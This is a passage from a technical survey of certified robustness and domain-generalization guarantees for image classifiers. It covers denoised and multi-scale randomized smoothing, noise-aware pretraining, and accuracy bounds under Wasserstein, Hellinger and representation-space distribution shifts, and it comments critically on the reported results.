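These results come from 100 images, so each percentage point is one image and the differences between the last two columns are uncertain. The effect of fine-tuning is clearer, since fine-tuning with random noise alone raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 30% to 39%. That gain is about as large as the one Jang and colleagues report over Carlini and colleagues, so much of Jang and colleagues' improvement on ImageNet may come from fine-tuning on denoised images in general and not from the filter.

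On CIFAR-10, the study's accuracies for g, 79.0% with random noise and 75.2% with harmful noise, seem to belong to different noise levels. Its table gives the best classifier at each radius, and the 75.2% also appears beside radius 1.0, which no classifier can certify at σ = 0.25. The random-noise figure beside that radius is 72.8%, so harmful noise probably raised accuracy by 2.4 points at the higher noise level.

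Both fixes adapt a classifier to one denoiser's outputs on source images. Their results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet don't show whether this adaptation would help or hurt on sketches or foggy images, where the denoiser may make different errors.

### Using several noise levels

Jeong and Shin (2023), who also proposed consistency regularization, distinguish two kinds of error in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*. In the first, heavy noise has hidden too much of the picture, so the votes are spread across classes. In the second, most votes go to the same wrong class, often because the denoiser has a bias, such as drawing the animal it associates with a certain background.

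Less noise can correct the first kind of error. Jeong and Shin begin with a high σ and accept the answer if one class has more than half the votes. Otherwise, they repeat this with a lower σ. Choosing σ separately for each image normally invalidates the proof, but they account for this in their certificate by also checking the noisier classifiers that abstained.

Suppose the classifier at σ = 1.0 gives 40% of its votes to "cat", the most for any class, and abstains. At σ = 0.25, "dog" wins with 95% of the votes. The usual radius would be 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.95), or 0.41. But an attacker could also try to make the noisier classifier confident that the picture shows a cat. By the same formula, this cannot happen within 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.60), or 0.25. The combined system's certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.25.

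The procedure can't correct the second kind of error, because it stops as soon as the noisiest classifier is confident. Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tune the denoiser to give consistent results when it can recover the original image and varied results when it can't, so that the votes scatter and the procedure moves on to a lower σ. In one case, combining the procedure with fine-tuning raised accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5% and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%.

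This recovers a lot of accuracy, but many of the recovered images have only small certificates. The method is weakest when the denoiser consistently draws the wrong object, as it might for images from a new domain. The system then accepts the mistake at the highest noise level and never tries the lower ones.

### Pretrained models on other collections

Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged, so it can turn large pretrained models into certified ones. Jeong and Shin designed their method with models such as CLIP in mind. CLIP can classify images without training on the task (zero-shot classification) by comparing each image with written descriptions of the possible classes.

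The theorem covers a zero-shot classifier if the engineer fixes the descriptions before certification. The denoiser, the model and the list of descriptions then make up f, and the certificate protects only against changes to the pixels. Adding a class or rewording a description creates a different f, so the engineer has to count the votes again.

In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested whether answers remain accurate after denoising. They used DINOv2, a large vision model that provides general image features for many tasks. They ran clean pictures from collections other than ImageNet through a diffusion denoiser trained on ImageNet, once with very little noise and once with heavy noise, and measured how well small task-specific networks could use DINOv2's features. The table gives results for the smallest version of DINOv2.

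| Task | Original images | Low noise, then denoised | High noise, then denoised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, PascalVOC (accuracy) | 94.9% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| Outlining objects, PascalVOC (mean overlap) | 79.3% | 79.0% | 61.3% |
| Finding pictures of the same building (mean average precision) | 84.5% | 83.8% | 62.0% |
| Estimating distance, indoor scenes (error, lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

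Larger versions of DINOv2 started out more accurate but lost about the same 14 points of classification accuracy at high noise. A larger model therefore didn't make up for what the denoiser had removed or changed. In one example, a boat disappeared from the denoised picture, and the network that outlines objects found nothing.

Certificates at the low noise setting would be tiny, although the results there look reassuring. If the denoiser follows its usual schedule, the high setting corresponds to a σ of about 1.0 and the low one to about 0.02. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the largest radius the low setting could certify is less than 0.1.

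Belousov and colleagues computed no certificates, and they measured accuracy on denoised copies without taking a vote. Smoothing could correct some of the mistakes, since g is correct whenever most of the votes are. The experiment also doesn't show that leaving ImageNet made the denoiser worse. PascalVOC contains photographs of common objects, so the change of domain is mild, and the task is easier because there are only 20 classes. BEiT-large lost twice as many points on ImageNet itself at σ = 1.0. A more informative test would certify the same classifier on photographs and drawings, with and without a denoiser trained on both.

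### Learning about noise before learning the task

Another way to reuse a model is to include noise in its pretraining. In *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pretrained a network on small versions of ImageNet pictures, adding a random amount of noise, sometimes none, to each. They then fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-10. In some experiments they fine-tuned it only on clean images, so any ability to recognize noisy images must have come from pretraining.

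The table distinguishes the accuracy of the base classifier f on clean images from that of the smoothed classifier g at σ = 0.25.

| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy of f | Accuracy of g | Certified accuracy, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, then clean | 97.8% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| σ = 0.25 in both | 82.7% | 89.7% | 78.6% |
| Mixed noise, then clean | 98.0% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| Mixed noise in both | 97.9% | 88.7% | 77.6% |
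| Best model in the main comparison | 98.0% | 90.2% | 80.1% |

In the third row, the network learned a new task from clean images alone and still recognized most noisy ones. This supports Alhamoud and colleagues' explanation for PACS, that insensitivity to noise can carry over to new images. However, it isn't domain generalization, because the network was trained on labelled CIFAR-10 images, and ImageNet contains many of the same animals and vehicles.

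The 98.0% clean accuracy is that of f, which has no certificate. The certified classifier, g, has an accuracy of 85.5% after clean fine-tuning and about 90% for the best model. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless present the method as keeping both high clean accuracy and strong certificates.

In the second row, a network trained only on noisy images is 82.7% accurate on clean ones, which are unfamiliar to it, but its smoothed version is 89.7% accurate. Mixed noise improves the accuracy of f by 15 points, but even the best model improves the accuracy of g by only half a point. The more practical benefit of mixed noise is that one network can serve several noise levels and tasks.

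The gap between f and g was wider on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. After one pass through the clean training images, f was 79.4% accurate and g was 54.6% accurate, with a certified accuracy of 41.9% at radius 0.25. Training on noisy CIFAR-100 images without pretraining gave 47.5% and 33.6%. Pretraining therefore helped, but it didn't eliminate the loss of clean accuracy.

The method also depends on the type of normalization the network uses. With batch normalization, g's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after clean fine-tuning was only 18.1%, although f reached 98.3%. Batch normalization layers compute their mean and variance from a mixture of clean and noisy images during pretraining, but from only clean images during fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues argue that adapting to the new statistics makes the network lose its ability to handle noise. With three alternatives that compute the statistics separately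 for each image, g's accuracy was 83.9% to 87.7%.

Returning f's accurate answer with g's certificate doesn't avoid the loss of clean accuracy, because an attacker who can't change g's answer within the certified radius may still be able to change f's. A safer design answers only when f and g agree. Within the radius, an attacker could then make the system refuse to answer but could not make it give a different label. On clean images, though, it can be right only where g is right, so it is no more accurate than g.

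## Guarantees about accuracy on a whole shifted distribution

An engineer who takes a classifier to a new hospital usually wants to know how many slides it will label correctly there. The engineer can't learn this in advance from certificates for single slides, because computing a certificate requires the slide itself, and a wrong label can have a large certified radius. Some researchers therefore argue for a lower bound on accuracy that holds for every distribution of images within a set distance of the source. The usefulness of this bound depends mostly on how they measure that distance.

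*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) gives an early guarantee of this kind. It applies only to networks whose output changes smoothly with the input, and it requires a bound on how quickly the output can change. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022), Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues argue that such bounds become extremely large for deep networks, and they instead use random noise, which works with any network.

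### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between the source and target domains is the smallest average distance between paired images, over all ways of pairing each source image with a target image of the same class. For example, if the target domain consists of the source images with small changes, the Wasserstein distance is at most the average size of those changes, because one possible pairing matches each image with its changed copy.

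A certified radius limits the change to each image, while a bound on Wasserstein distance limits only the average change. A limit on the average suits natural changes such as weather, which affects some images more than others. It also allows for an attacker who skips the images on which the classifier is hard to fool and makes larger changes to the rest.

Kumar and colleagues treat images with different labels as infinitely far apart, so a source image can only be paired with a target image that has the same label. If 30% of the source slides contain tumours and 40% of the target slides do, some target tumour slides have no partner, and the Wasserstein distance is infinite however similar the slides look. The guarantee therefore covers changes in appearance but not in how common each class is.

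### From one image to an average

The guarantee applies to a classifier that adds Gaussian noise to an image once and returns the answer of the base classifier f, without taking a vote. An image's score is the share of its noisy copies that f classifies correctly, which is also the chance that the noisy classifier is right on that image.

If an image moves by a distance d, its cloud of noisy copies moves by d too. As in the proof for single images, the worst case is an f whose right and wrong answers lie on either side of a flat plane. Here the plane is halfway between the two clouds, d/2 from each centre, so f is right on a share Φ(d/2σ) of one cloud and 1 − Φ(d/2σ) of the other. No score can therefore change by more than

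ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1.

Now pair the source and target images in the way that gives the Wasserstein distance W. The average score changes by at most the average of ψ(d) over all pairs. The curve ψ is concave, meaning that it rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the average of ψ(d) is never larger than ψ of the average distance. This step is known as Jensen's inequality, and it gives

target accuracy ≥ source accuracy − ψ(W).

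At σ = 0.25 and W = 0.1, ψ(W) is 2Φ(0.2) − 1, or 0.159, so accuracy can fall by up to about 16 percentage points. A classifier with 90% accuracy on source images would still have at least 74% on the shifted images. For a given W, the bound on the loss is largest when every image moves by the same amount. If half the images moved by 0.2 and the rest did not move, the bound would be 15.5 points. If a tenth of them moved by 1.0, it would be 9.5 points.

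The bound is conservative because it does not account for how f votes on the source images. If every image moved by exactly 0.1, the worst-case formula for single images would guarantee 81% instead of 74%.

These figures are for accuracy on one noisy copy per image, not for the majority vote of the smoothed classifier g. If accuracy on single copies is at least a, then g is right on at least a share 2a − 1 of the images, because the correct class gets at most half the votes when g is wrong. A guarantee of 74% for single copies therefore gives a guarantee of only 48% for g.

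The method is fast because it works with single copies, so a prediction takes one run of the network. Kumar and colleagues certified a whole distribution in about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples. They state 99.9% confidence in the source accuracy, but CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so the samples can't all come from different images and the true confidence is somewhat lower.

The argument requires only that the score lies between 0 and 1. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) describe randomized smoothing in similarly general terms, as a way to certify averages of bounded functions under the shift caused by adversarial perturbations. Kumar and colleagues' approach extends this to any shift, natural or adversarial, within the chosen Wasserstein distance.

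For pixel changes, the guarantee is useful only when that distance is very small. With 90% source accuracy and σ = 0.25, the guaranteed accuracy reaches zero at an average shift of 0.82. If a photograph and a sketch of the same scene are at least 78 apart, the guaranteed accuracy is zero at this σ, and limiting the loss to 16 points would require a σ of at least 195.

Pixel noise is more useful against attacks, which make much smaller changes. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy that Kumar and colleagues guaranteed was far higher than an ordinary network's accuracy under an attack that skipped the images needing the largest changes.

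### Adding noise to colour instead of pixels

A visible colour change is large in pixel distance but can be small when measured by the parameter that produces it. The same proof works with noise added to that parameter, as long as applying two changes in a row has the same effect as applying their sum once.

Kumar and colleagues describe a change in colour balance with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A value of 1 doubles a colour's intensity and −1 halves it. The program then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. Doubling the red in every image is therefore a shift of at most 1. If the Gaussian noise added to these three numbers has level 10, one of the levels they used, such a shift can reduce accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

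Noise this strong multiplies the colour channels by such different factors that usually only one remains visible. Kumar and colleagues also tested a simpler version, which picks one colour channel at random, rescales it and blanks out the others. Changing the colour balance then has no effect on what the network receives, so ψ is zero at every distance. A similar method protects against hue changes by rotating all the hues in an image around the colour wheel by a random angle.

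| Change to CIFAR-10 images | Randomization | Largest possible loss for an average shift t | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour balance | One colour channel chosen at random | 0 | 87.1% at any distance |
| Hue | Random rotation through the full colour wheel | 0 | 87.9% at any distance |
| Brightness and saturation | Each setting drawn evenly between 0 and 12 | t/12 | Falls by 8.3 points for each unit of t |

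The accuracy figures stay constant under changes of hue because the randomization hides those changes completely. A network that received only greyscale images computed from a quantity unaffected by hue would also keep its accuracy, and this would be clear without a theorem. The theorem is more useful for brightness and saturation, where the randomization hides only part of the change.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, found that the guaranteed accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of a network trained without the smoothing noise, even though they altered the test images at random rather than in the most harmful way. They report similar trends on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

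Neither version tests geometric changes. The theorem would cover moving an image sideways if the pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, because two such moves in a row are exactly equivalent to one move by their combined distance. Rotations on a pixel grid do not combine exactly in this way. The 2022 version leaves weather and facial expressions to future research.

An engineer can sometimes bound the distance before collecting any images from the new domain. For example, if two cameras differ only in colour balance, and the manufacturer limits how much it can vary, that limit gives a bound. Kumar and colleagues point out that one can obtain a guarantee for a chosen distance without computing the real distance. But to rely on the guarantee at a particular hospital, someone must show that the hospital's images are within the chosen distance. This was easy in the experiments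 because the researchers made the shifted images themselves.

The guarantee also does not cover a domain that differs in anything besides the chosen settings. If no change of hue can turn source images into target images, the distance is infinite and the 87.9% does not apply. New slides may differ in focus and tissue thickness as well as colour.

### Hellinger distance: the same images in different proportions

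Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, need no smoothing at all. Their guarantee uses the Hellinger distance, which compares how often each image occurs in two distributions and ignores how similar different images look. If p and q are the two probability densities, the distance H satisfies

H² = 1 − ∫√(p(z)q(z)) dz,

where z is an image with its label. H is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no images in common.

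The proof treats the square root of a distribution as an arrow of length 1. The angle θ between the source and target arrows satisfies cos θ = 1 − H². Each arrow can be split into a part for the images that f classifies correctly and a part for those it gets wrong, and the squared length of the second part is the error rate. If the source error rate is e, the source arrow therefore makes an angle α with the "all correct" direction, where sin²α = e. Turning the arrow by θ can increase that angle to at most α + θ, so

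target error ≤ sin²(α + θ).

Once α + θ reaches 90 degrees, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. Weber and colleagues use matrix algebra to prove a more general result for any bounded measure of loss, and their formula for classification error simplifies to this bound. The formula uses no information about f except its error rate on source images.

The bound is tight. The worst target distribution contains only source images, but the ones that f misclassifies are more common. The table gives the guaranteed accuracy for two classifiers, ignoring sampling error. For scale, the second column shows how many source images would have to be replaced by entirely new ones to produce each distance.

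| Hellinger distance | Source images replaced | Guaranteed accuracy if source accuracy is 95% | Guaranteed accuracy if source accuracy is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 87% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 76% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 63% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 34% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Weber and colleagues applied the method to EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of roughly 85%. They present the result as the first non-vacuous guarantee of this kind on ImageNet. It holds with 99% confidence. They plot it as a curve, so the last column gives only approximate values. Certifying such a large network is an advance over the method of Sinha and colleagues, which gave much weaker guarantees even on small networks in a test with artificial data.

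Accuracy can fall quickly at small distances. An engineer who knew that exactly 2% of the images were new and the rest unchanged could work out the worst case without the formula. If f misclassified every new image, accuracy would fall from 95% to about 93%. The guarantee at that distance is only 87%, because it also covers distributions with more of the images f tends to misclassify.

Weber and colleagues describe their certificates on coloured MNIST as quite tight. In the training images, the digits 0 to 4 are always green and 5 to 9 always red, and the test images have these colours swapped. The network classifies all the training images correctly but fails on the swapped ones. If a share m of the images is swapped, the true error is about m. The bound is also about m, because α is 0 and sin²θ is m. This agreement follows from how they built the test, and counting the swapped images gives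 the same answer. When all the images are swapped, the guaranteed accuracy is zero.

They also tested changes in how common the classes are, using 100,000 random class mixes for CIFAR-10 and for a collection of text reviews. The measured errors stayed well within the bounds. The Hellinger distance is easy to calculate here from the class proportions. But because the test assumes that the examples within each class stay the same, anyone who knows the new proportions can calculate the new accuracy directly from f's accuracy on each class.

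The Hellinger distance is useless for most changes of domain. Photographs and sketches, for example, have no images in common, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection to such measures in general. The guarantee suits a change of mix, such as more night scenes in a collection that already has some. Even then, the engineer needs to know the distance, and Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating it from data "remains largely an open problem".

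### The worst case inside the network

In *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022) measure distance between the features a network extracts, not between the images. They wanted a better test for domain generalization methods, which researchers usually judge on a few target domains. In one experiment, they trained networks on the cartoons and sketches in PACS and tested them on art and photographs. Both test styles were about equally far from the training styles, but accuracy on them differed by about 15 points, so a good result on one target doesn't imply a good result on another at the same distance.

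An alternative is to calculate the highest average loss that any distribution within a chosen distance could cause. This calculation uses the representation space, where each image is represented by the list of numbers that the network passes to its final layer. Many domain generalization methods train the network to bring the source domains together in this space, which may bring an unseen domain closer too.

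Searching over every possible distribution directly is impossible, but an equivalent problem is manageable. Let ρ limit the Wasserstein distance, here computed from squared distances, and let γ be a price for each unit of squared distance moved. The highest average loss is then

the minimum over γ ≥ 0 of γρ² + the average over source points z₀ of max_z [loss(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖²].

Each point moves to wherever the extra loss most exceeds a penalty for moving, and the program adjusts the size of the penalty until the average movement fits the limit. This takes about a minute for 1,000 images because only the final layer lies between z and the output. However, the program approximates the maximum in small steps, and the result is a strict guarantee only if those steps reach it.

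In the worst case for accuracy, the points closest to a decision boundary move just across it, until the allowed distance is used up. Mehra and colleagues define a distance of 1 as the one at which every point has crossed, so the guaranteed accuracy there is zero by definition. With G2DM, one of the methods they tested, accuracy was between 75% and 90% on real domains at a distance of 1.2, even though the guaranteed accuracy at that distance is zero.

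They mostly report cross-entropy loss instead, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The table compares G2DM with Wasserstein matching, which reduces the Wasserstein distance between source domains during training. Their own addition, DR-DG, also trains the network on the worst-case points. The rows with DR-DG use its strongest setting.

| Training | Art: accuracy | Art: actual / worst-case loss | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: actual / worst-case loss |
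|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein matching | 73.2% | 0.82 / 2.63 | 91.6% | 0.35 / 2.14 |
| The same with DR-DG | 74.2% | 0.88 / 1.53 | 89.4% | 0.48 / 1.27 |
| G2DM | 75.7% | 1.16 / 11.57 | 89.6% | 0.45 / 11.23 |
| The same with DR-DG | 70.7% | 1.05 / 8.26 | 85.7% | 0.50 / 8.29 |

The two basic methods, G2DM and Wasserstein matching, have similar accuracy, but G2DM's worst-case loss is four to five times as high. Mehra and colleagues note that the comparison favours Wasserstein matching because it uses the same kind of distance as the test. Worst-case loss also depends on the network's confidence, so multiplying all of its final scores by five would make the loss much higher without changing any predicted label.

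DR-DG reduces the worst-case loss in every row, but it sometimes lowers accuracy. The drop was larger on rotated MNIST digits. For networks trained with Wasserstein matching on digits turned by 0 and 15 degrees, DR-DG cut the worst-case loss at 45 degrees from 3.76 to 1.77, but accuracy there fell from 65.6% to 54.5%.

None of the worst-case losses in the table guarantees that the network will get even one image right. They are all above 0.69, and a network can have a loss that low while getting every image wrong, if it gives the correct class almost half the probability each time. The worst-case losses are more useful for comparing networks than for predicting accuracy.

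Mehra and colleagues argue that measuring distance in pixel space would be worse than measuring it in representation space. A network trained on digits rotated by up to 60 degrees was about 95% accurate on digits rotated by 75 degrees, although in pixel space the new domain was five times as far away as the distance at which accuracy can fall to zero. They acknowledge that the worst-case points in representation space may not correspond to any real image, but in their tests on rotated digits, restricting the search to real inputs gave similar losses.

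An engineer can't know the distance to a real target domain in this space without images from that domain, because the distance depends on how the trained network processes them. The images also need labels, since only images of the same class can be paired. But with labelled target images, the engineer can measure accuracy directly. If a classifier is right on 270 of 300 randomly chosen target images, its accuracy in that domain is at least about 87% with 95% confidence, whatever the distance from the source.
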